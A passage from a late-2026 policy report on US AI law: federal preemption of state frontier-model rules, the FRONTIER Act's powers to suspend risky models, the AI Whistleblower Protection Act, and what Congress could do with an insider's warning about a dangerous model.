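Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but that attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said it underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI, and warned that an overly restrictive law might face a legal challenge. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reports.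 The framework left Congress to write the preemption clause. A "minimally burdensome" standard is unlikely to give an official the power to demand test results or hold back a release.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their authority over what happens once a developer deploys a model.

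The draft offered much more in exchange than the moratorium had. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan, disclose their risk assessments and the results before each release, and give licensed auditors full access to records, staff and systems every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would have become a statutory body with $100 million a year for three years, ten times its current allocation. Employees who reported dangers would have gained federal protection. The freeze on state laws and the new transparency and audit duties would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

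The line between developing a model and deploying it was hard to apply to the laws that matter most here. The engineer runs her test during development, but California requires the company to publish the result when it deploys the model. Trahan's office evidently counted this requirement as regulating development, since it said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Critics told Tech Times that they saw little difference between federalizing the laws and abolishing them, though there is a difference if someone enforces the federal version.

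Unions and safety groups objected to the draft on the day it was released, and the Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors then divided the draft among several committees. They put the rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with two members from each party on 23 July.

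### What Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the word "development" from its preemption clause and lists three subjects that would belong to the federal government:

- disclosure "by a developer" of information about catastrophic risks, including its safety practices and test results;
- audits and other outside assessments of how a developer handles those risks;
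- reports "by a developer" to any government body about safety incidents, or about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" any law, regulation, order or other requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" with respect to those subjects.

"Adopt or enforce" covers existing laws as well as future ones, and "regulation" covers any rules that New York's new office might write. "New" is much harder to interpret. It could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, in which case SB 53 would survive because it dates from 2025. It could also mean any obligation that federal law does not itself impose, so that a state could keep enforcing duties identical to the federal ones. The sponsors intended neither reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section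 Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. But the summary is not part of the bill, and many judges give such documents little weight. Congress used clearer wording in its medical-device law, which bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let states enforce duties that matched the federal rules.

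"Artificial intelligence developers" means anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. The federal duties, however, start only at 10^26 training operations, and the official running the scheme could raise that threshold but not lower it. A state might therefore be unable to make a smaller developer report a safety incident, even though federal law would not require the report either. This gap would grow if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

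Section 9(c) is the savings clause. It preserves four kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers";
- rules for companies and people who deploy or use AI, as long as they put no substantive duties on developers over training, evaluation or release;
- protections for minors;
- rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

The first of these would save New York's section 740, California's general whistleblower statute and ordinary consumer-protection law. It would not save SB 53, which targets developers, so only the parts of SB 53 that Section 9(b) does not reach would survive.

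| Part of SB 53 | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation, and on contracts that stop employees from reporting | Survives | It concerns reports by employees, not by a developer |
| Anonymous internal channel | Probably survives | Information passes from the employee to the company |
| Monthly updates to the employee who reported | Unclear | The developer gives information to an "other person" |
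| Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Displaced | The third subject covers them directly |
| Published frameworks and test summaries | Displaced | The first subject covers them directly |
| Duty to follow the published framework | Unclear | It concerns conduct, though it depends on a disclosure |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Probably displaced | General laws against deception would remain |

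A developer sued by an employee could still argue that a state law protecting people who disclose test results imposes an obligation "with respect to" disclosure. In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), a case about a towing company, the Supreme Court treated the same phrase as a limit on preemption, which favours the employee. The developer might also claim that the state protection obstructs the federal scheme. This would be a strange argument, since the scheme lets the public report incidents and would work better if people dared to do so.

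Even if SB 53's ban on retaliation survived, it would protect fewer reports. It covers reports of danger and reports that the company has broken SB 53's own rules, but most of those rules would be gone. The engineer would still be protected, because she is reporting a danger. The colleague who finds her results in a shared folder would have to rely on the general statute, which covers violations of both state and federal law and so would cover a breach of the FRONTIER Act.

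### What the bill would put in place of the state rules

The commerce secretary would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive companies' reports and license the private organisations that assess the largest developers. The duties rise with size:

- Every frontier developer would publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it releases a model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
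- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would retain a licensed assessor with continuing access to its records and staff.

Some of these terms are stricter than California's. Loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost a company $30 million. A developer that redacted a result from its public report would have to send the under secretary the full version.

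State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would block theirs while it was pending. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle cheaply.

The most important new power, in Section 8, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment, and in an urgent case without first letting the developer respond. The order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing and could challenge a final order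 in court. Violating an order could bring fines of $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

Suppose the engineer finds her result on 10 June and the release is set for 24 June. If her report persuaded the secretary by 20 June, a provisional order could hold the model until 4 August. This would help her equally in versions A and B, because the order depends on the danger rather than on a false statement. No other federal or state law clearly gives an official that power over a model for American users.

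Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If fear of a catastrophe motivated the export-control directive against Claude Fable 5, the bill would have made that directive unenforceable. The FTC could not seek an injunction based on the same danger either. This would protect companies from improvised orders like the one Anthropic received, but if the commerce secretary refused to act, an insider would have no other federal way to stop a release on that ground.

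### The missing route for employees

The bill would require the under secretary to set up a confidential way for a "frontier developer or member of the public" to report a critical safety incident. The engineer is a member of the public, but her finding would not count as an incident, just as it does not under SB 53. A second channel, for reports of catastrophic risk, is open only to large developers. The under secretary "shall review" what companies send but only "may review" what others send.

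The bill also omits the June draft's ban on retaliation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum essay on the bill, argues that this is odd in a bill with a reporting channel, because employees could use the channel and "just can't keep their job afterward". This criticism is fair for employees in states without a law like California's SB 53, but it is too pessimistic about California, because SB 53 protects reports to a federal authority and would probably survive Section 9.

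An insider might do better to go through the licensed assessor. A very large developer would have to give its assessor access to personnel, and an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. An evaluation engineer answering the assessor's questions would be doing her job, so her managers would find it harder to accuse her of leaking. But she would depend on the assessor to ask, and SB 53 does not list outside assessors among the recipients of protected reports.

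Section 9 has no separate starting date, so it would displace state rules when the bill became law. The federal incident channel could take another 180 days, and the published frameworks could take a year. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which praised the bill as the strongest federal proposal so far, asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their replacements were ready, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Without that change, there could be a half-year gap in which developers would not have to report losing control of a model to either California's emergency office or the under secretary. Section 9 also has no expiry date, while the June draft's freeze would have ended after three years.

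### Trahan's move from a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, Section 9 sets a ceiling on state law, so Illinois could not keep an audit requirement stricter than the federal one. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption", which would displace only weaker state laws, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

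Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents stays at 72 hours, California's 15 days is weaker, while New York and Illinois have the same deadline as the federal bill. But California's law, SB 53, protects employees, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not. A judge who compared whole statutes might strike down all of SB 53 because of its deadline, including the employee protections, while one who compared individual provisions would remove only the deadline. Federal health-privacy rules compare individual provisions and define when a state provision is "more stringent". Trahan's bill would need a similar definition. A stricter rule also isn't always safer. For example, requiring companies to publish every jailbreak in full would increase disclosure but might help attackers.

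The summary doesn't specify who would judge whether a state law is protective enough, a question Broadband Breakfast raised before the December panel. If the bill doesn't either, judges would decide in individual lawsuits, probably after a developer had refused to comply. Congress could instead give the decision to the under secretary, but the Clean Air Act shows how such decisions can change with the administration. It lets California set its own vehicle emission standards if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. The first Trump administration withdrew the state's waiver for greenhouse gases in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. If the under secretary had a similar role, an administration that called Utah's modest bill "unfixable" could decide whether California's law was protective enough to remain in force.

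### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a model once and usually releases it nationwide. California's rules for that model therefore affect customers in Texas who had no vote on them, and the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone. A danger such as a biological weapon is also national, and the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons specialists to assess it. Fifty states would have to compete for the few people who understand frontier models. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the December panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith.

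Industry also objects to the cost of differing state laws. Schruers warned at the same panel that states could define AI products differently and that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too hard. His association, CCIA, counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

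Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" while focusing on the largest companies and the most advanced models (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). His co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said of the June draft that America should not regulate itself "into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

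The argument about catastrophic risk is much stronger than the argument about a patchwork of state laws. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a large developer could probably follow all three at little extra cost. The $600 billion estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of sending an incident report to two offices instead of one.

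### The case for state authority

State legislators can point out that they acted while Congress did not. Every enforceable American duty to publish a frontier model's safety results comes from a state, and the federal bill borrows heavily from those laws. Preemption would stop states from trying new approaches while models change faster than federal statutes. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state lawmakers had been a "backstop" during two decades in which Congress failed to write rules for technology, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposes any preemption of state power over AI development.

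State lawmakers are also worried about the wording of the June draft's freeze. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against it, predicting that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" to strike down state measures, Broadband Breakfast reports. The doubts about the meaning of "new" and "with respect to" explain their concern.

Alan Butler of EPIC accepts that a federal law could provide consistency, but he wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. He argued at the December panel that ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct clash between state and federal law. This answers the patchwork argument fairly well, since a developer that met the strongest rule would usually meet the others. It does less for companies that fear a state will pass a stricter rule next year, which is what industry most wants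 to prevent.

Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, so resistance to preemption is not only a Democratic position. But a governor could easily want to keep the power to regulate AI without wanting to use it.

### Would an insider be better off with one federal regulator?

The FRONTIER Act could help someone with the engineer's evidence more than all the state laws combined. The commerce secretary could act on the danger itself within days, while a state attorney general would first have to convince a judge that the release broke a rule. If every official were equally willing to help, the engineer should go to the secretary.

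Officials won't be equally willing to act on a warning. The commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure and would appoint the under secretary, who would have no independence from the administration and no veto over its decisions. The bill would not let an employee, a state or a court force the secretary to issue an order. Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, might well act on an insider's report, since his department took Claude Fable 5 offline over a less serious concern, but perhaps not if the company were on good terms with the White House.

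State offices have less power than federal agencies, but they don't all depend on the same person. If California's attorney general ignored an insider's report, New York's might read it, and a hostile president could not dismiss either of them. This matters more for the insider than for the public, because she risks her career on one report and can't easily tell in advance which official will take it seriously.

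State and federal offices do different jobs, though, so the choice between them is partly a false one. A state office can investigate, and could embarrass a federal department that has done nothing, but only the federal power could hold back the model. Under the introduced bill, states would keep some of that role by enforcing the federal rules, unless the Justice Department sued first. Trahan's floor would also let them keep their own stricter rules. A floor with Section 8 and a ban on retaliation would be clearly better for the engineer than either the present state laws or the July bill. The July bill would be better than the present laws only if the commerce secretary were willing to use it. Otherwise it would be worse.

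Whether a government body can act on a warning could also depend on staffing. The June draft would have authorised $300 million for CAISI over three years. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary charge large developers for the cost of registering them, but it does not set aside money to hire people who could check a biological-weapons result before the release date.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

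In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven bills containing other parts of the June draft had passed the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as still before the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill does not appear to have had a vote since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

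The Republican majority leader, John Thune, has led Senate talks with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the talks do not appear to have produced a public bill. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the agenda in January, when Democrats take the majority with 56 seats.

Trahan may go ahead in the new House without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats, enough to pass a federal floor without Republican votes. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. While this remains the case, Congress is equally unlikely to create a federal regulator the engineer could warn and to take away the state offices she can warn now.

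## Whistleblower bills and congressional investigations

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary hold back a dangerous model, but it would not help employees fired for reporting one. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect them. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would also protect people who take a warning to Congress, where Democrats will control the committees from January 2027.

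### Who and what the Act would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike California's SB 53, it has no computing or revenue threshold and is not limited to staff who work on safety. The engineer would qualify, and so would the colleague who found her results in a shared folder. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, wants the bill to pass but notes that it covers only these groups. Someone who tested a model for free would have no protection, because the bill applies only to employers who pay the person.

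Under the bill, a worker could report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. She could also report an "AI violation", defined as a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill's words about danger make it useful in version B, where the company has published nothing false. Her managers have seen the result and are going ahead with the release, which she could reasonably call a failure to respond. They might answer that they did respond, perhaps with a filter that blocked most of her prompts. She would not have to prove them wrong, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. LawAI considers this standard the bill's most important feature.

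Courts have some experience applying this standard because it comes from the law that protects federal employees. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) involved a police chief who had told a newspaper that too few officers were patrolling a busy parkway. A federal appeals court asked how likely, how soon and how serious the harm might be. The engineer's evidence is strong on timing and seriousness. Her company would probably dispute the likelihood, because an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

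The bill has no threshold like SB 53's, but the danger must be to safety, health or national security. It might not cover an employee who saw that a model could help an extortionist empty bank accounts.

### Recipients and trade secrets

S. 1792 protects reports to "the appropriate regulatory official", the attorney general, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, but it does not list journalists. The bill does not limit the agencies to federal ones, so New York's new office would probably count. It is doubtful that CAISI would, because it regulates nobody. The phrase "appropriate regulatory official" suits an industry that has a regulator, and it is hard to say who that official would be for a frontier model.

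The engineer's nondisclosure agreement would no longer be much of an obstacle, because no contract could waive her rights under the bill. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the bill protects only a "lawful act" and does not extend the federal trade-secret immunity to warnings about dangers that break no law. A company could argue that she broke the law by handing over her file and so lost the bill's protection. A judge might well reject that argument, because accepting it would defeat the bill in the cases its wording on danger was written to cover. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

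### How a retaliation claim would proceed

If the company releases the model on 24 June and fires the engineer the next day, under S. 1792 she would first have to complain to the Labor Department, following a procedure Congress wrote for airline workers. She would have 90 days, until 23 September. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit as six years, but in the bill that limit applies only to a lawsuit, which she can't bring until she has complained to the department. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could lose her claim.

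The burdens of proof would be the same as under SB 53. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and request a jury trial. A complaint filed on 1 July would reach the 180-day mark on 28 December, six months after the release.

If she won, the company would have to give her back her job with the same seniority, pay twice her lost wages with interest, and compensate her for other losses and legal costs. It could not force her into arbitration. Unlike the SEC's whistleblower programme or the False Claims Act, the bill would not give her a share of any penalty.

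Congress has long passed whistleblower laws one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces them back to a 1978 law on nuclear energy. Nuclear power and aviation already had safety regulators when Congress protected their workers. The airline procedure requires the Labor Department to tell the Federal Aviation Administration about each complaint and the evidence for it, but S. 1792 would have the department notify only the people named in the complaint, including the employer. The department could spend six months on the engineer's case without any AI official learning from it that the model was on sale.

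### Grassley's request and the defence bill

Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the chairman of the Senate's health, education and labour committee to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from Senator Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The Legal 500 still described the Act as pending on 5 November, so the attempt evidently failed, though it is unclear who objected.

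The failure is weak evidence that the bill lacked support, because one senator can block a bill that the other 99 like. On 16 September, Rand Paul of Kentucky had blocked a request by John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay (News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). In the Senate's last week before the election, senators from both parties blocked several more bills this way, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

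In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 as introduced already covers them. Negotiators had not finished the defence bill at the start of December, and it was not publicly known whether the final text would include the amendment. Most public attention had gone to a separate dispute in the bill over AI chip exports to China. If the amendment is dropped, Grassley will have to start again as a member of the minority after S. 1792 lapses on 3 January.

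The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, also included whistleblower protections. Like Grassley's proposals, it would have held workers to a reasonable-belief standard, protected reports inside and outside the company, and barred agreements that force disputes into arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues regard S. 1792 as the strongest of the three and praise the draft only "to an extent". But the draft, unlike S. 1792, would also have required developers to publish test results and submit to audits, so an official who received an insider's report could have had a rule to enforce.

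The FRONTIER Act may leave out the protection only because employment protections usually belong to the labour committees. Its sponsors probably did not object on principle, since Jay Obernolte also co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill and said that people who identify threats must be able to "speak up without fear of retaliation".

### Protecting the reporter and obliging the recipient

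S. 1792 bars employers from retaliating against a worker who reports a danger. Neither the bill nor the nearly identical amendment requires the recipient to investigate the report or sets a deadline for answering it, so the attorney general could ignore the engineer's file without breaking the law.

Congress has required agencies to investigate warnings in other areas. A federal employee who sees a substantial and specific danger can report it to the Office of Special Counsel. If that office finds a substantial likelihood that the report is correct, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and reply in writing, and the special counsel sends the reply to the president and Congress. A worker at a private company can ask the Labor Department to inspect a dangerous workplace, and the department must do so if it finds reasonable grounds. S. 1792 takes its standard of danger from the law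 for federal employees but doesn't require any agency to investigate. Adding that requirement would be harder for AI because Congress would first have to choose an agency and give it the power to inspect developers.

The bill's supporters can reasonably reply that officials can't act on a danger they have never heard of, and that warnings may create political pressure even if no law requires a response. Senator Coons's office (2025) presented the bill partly as a way for Congress to learn about dangers known only to the companies.

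In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed fears about their own products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that within about a week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Other members revived older proposals or started new groups. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, and Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

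An earlier case suggests that this kind of pressure can last for years without producing a law. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the company's research on harm to young users. Blumenthal, who led the hearing, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following February with the Republican Marsha Blackburn. KUNC reports that senators blocked it, along with other bills, in September 2026, almost five years after Haugen testified. Sayidali and colleagues describe faster results in finance, where Enron's collapse led to one whistleblower law and the 2008 crisis led to another.

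The reply therefore gives good reason to think that protection would bring more dangers to light, but little reason to think that anyone would act in time. It also depends on someone making the warning public, because a report kept confidential in an agency's files puts no pressure on anyone to act. Members of Congress are the recipients most likely to make a warning public.

### What a committee could do with the engineer's file

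Congress is easier to approach than most federal agencies. Members and committees accept tips directly, and the House Whistleblower Ombuds trains staff to handle them safely. The engineer may already have some protection if she goes to Congress. New York's section 740 counts Congress among the public bodies a worker may inform. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who tell a member of Congress about fraud on shareholders, and that could cover version A. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which a court might or might not read to include a senator.

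A committee would probably begin with a letter asking the company for its biological test results. In version B, the company's public silence is lawful, but hiding the results from the committee could be a crime, because lying to a congressional investigation is illegal. The company could decline to answer a letter, so the committee might have to issue a subpoena. Many House chairs can do that alone, while Senate chairs usually need the minority's agreement or a committee vote. Since *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), courts have generally refused to block a committee's subpoena in advance. The company would have to comply, negotiate, or refuse and risk a contempt case.

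Contempt of Congress can bring up to a year in prison, but the full House or Senate has to refer the case, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A department reluctant to pursue a developer could decline. For private companies, the Senate can instead ask a federal court to enforce its subpoena.

The committee could then use the engineer's results to question the company's chief executive in public. It could refer evidence of fraud to the Justice Department, the FTC or the SEC, though none of them would have to open a case. It could also ask the commerce secretary, under oath, what he had done about her warning. That may be the most useful pressure, because an official would know that if he ignored her, he might have to explain why in a televised hearing.

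None of this would legally delay the release. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee can't fine a developer, withdraw a model or order further tests. Committees also don't usually act within two weeks. One of the biggest technology stories of the year was a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a major customer suspected of sending restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal broke on 29 October and that the Senate Banking Committee scheduled testimony from Nvidia's chief executive for 3 December, five weeks later.

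A single member of Congress can act much faster. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. If a senator believed the engineer's warning, they could announce the next morning that a model about to go on sale helped people make biological weapons. A responsible senator would leave out the prompts. The company might then postpone the release to protect its reputation or share price, though it would have no duty to. Malicious users could also learn from the announcement which model to try.

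Before taking that risk, the senator would need someone to check the result. Senate staff can use three AI chat services but not the more capable agents, because the official in charge of Senate cybersecurity has not authorised them, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). There are good security reasons for caution, but the policy leaves staff with little direct experience of the systems they are supposed to oversee. They can ask for help from outside evaluators or the Government Accountability Office, which has its own science and technology team, but neither could easily finish a biological-weapons assessment before the release.

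### Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI

Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley is one of the Republicans most willing to regulate AI companies. Besides his evaluation bill with Blumenthal, he is an original co-sponsor of S. 1792. An OpenAI employee with evidence about the attack would therefore have had a senator in the majority party who wanted to hear it.

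The inquiry does not appear to have produced public findings, and Hawley will be in the minority from January. He could keep writing letters and questioning witnesses, but he would need Democrats' help to compel cooperation. They might help, since Blumenthal shares his interest and the two have worked together on AI for years. Hawley's position in his own party is less secure, since Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation".

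### What the Democratic majorities have promised

From January, Democratic chairs will decide what the committees of both chambers investigate. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night that all the subpoenas would require new forests. Lau and colleagues describe a Tech Policy Press tracker of lawmakers' promises, whose subjects include AI companies, Nvidia and its chips, data centres, surveillance, Elon Musk, and the White House's relations with the industry. Democrats and outside groups have also signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, the subject closest to the engineer's warning.

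An investigation into incident disclosure could help the insider. Staff would already be collecting documents from developers and might ask about dangerous results that a company had found but not published. They would also have a reason to protect their sources. But most of the subjects on the tracker concern money, politics or government technology. A committee with limited staff may well choose to investigate Nvidia's chip sales or Musk's contracts rather than a technical dispute about whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen.

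Democrats have not agreed on who should lead the work. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to his party's leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, had not ruled it out by October, but in November some incoming chairs were reportedly lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not given his view on the idea. A select committee with its own technical staff could give insiders an obvious place to go. Without one, the engineer would have to guess whether to take her warning to the commerce, science, homeland security or judiciary committee.

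### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

In November a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to help write AI bills. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus will also respond quickly, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress.

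A caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so companies could ignore its questions. But its Republican members would make it harder to dismiss an insider's warning as a partisan attack, and it could pass the warning to a committee with subpoena power. Under S. 1792, telling any member of the caucus would count as a protected report. However, the caucus's response role starts with an incident, and the engineer wants someone to act before there is one.

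### Whether this amounts to a mandate

The incoming committees have legal authority to investigate AI companies and, after November, fairly clear political backing to do so. In that sense they have a mandate, much broader than the one the president has given his task forces. A Democratic chair who received the engineer's file would know that party leaders wanted the subject raised.

Congressional committees have a mandate to investigate and legislate, but Trump would probably veto a bill that turned their findings into a rule. The committees could put some pressure on him through the annual spending bills, for example by requiring CAISI to set up a confidential channel for AI company employees as a condition of its funding. The White House might accept that more readily than a new regulator, since it would cost little and put no duty on companies.

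Party interest could also distort Congress's response. Democrats have reason to pursue developers close to Trump, and the tracker's attention to Musk suggests that an insider at xAI would get a quick hearing. Democrats might be reluctant to embarrass a company that had quarrelled with the administration, although its Republican critics would welcome an insider's report. Executive branch officials, unlike Democrats, may be more interested in a company that the president dislikes. An engineer who can't tell which way her employer's politics will count may do best to send the same report to members of both parties.

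## What officials did after insiders spoke out, 2024 to 2026

Insiders at AI companies have warned the public several times since 2024, so the argument that no government body is left to act can be checked against what officials did. The warnings mostly led to hearings, letters and bills. Officials used their legal powers mainly after a company had disclosed an incident itself.

### The right-to-warn letter and the SEC complaint

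On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn*. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to let staff raise risks anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They didn't report a particular danger, so an agency would have had nothing to investigate.

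Fifteen weeks later, one of them, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*). Senators could have checked that claim, but the subcommittee does not appear to have published any findings on it. Eight months after the hearing, Senator Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill, S. 1792, which would protect people who report this kind of security lapse, but Congress has not passed it.

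In July 2024 whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employee agreements, alleging that they required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal regulators and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers seemed to cover these terms, and the agency had enforced it against another private company less than a year earlier. Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the complaint within weeks, but the SEC has announced no case in more than two years. OpenAI had begun to change its agreements before the complaint became public, which may have made a case less urgent. The SEC may also have lost interest after its leadership changed in January 2025.

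Also in 2024, a Microsoft software engineer complained to the FTC and to the company's board about Copilot Designer, an image generator that he said mixed gory, violent pictures with images of children. According to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. The FTC does not appear to have taken public action against the company over the product.

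The two agencies received these complaints under Biden, when their leaders were more willing to regulate technology companies. Their apparent inaction weakens the claim that deregulation since January 2025 removed a working system for handling insiders' warnings. But officials had less than a year to act on either complaint before the administration changed, so they might have responded given more time.

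### Warnings in the first half of 2026

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. She had also raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who cite a Wall Street Journal report. The public record does not show which account is right. She appears to have raised her objections inside OpenAI, and no official body is known to have taken up either the product or her dismissal.

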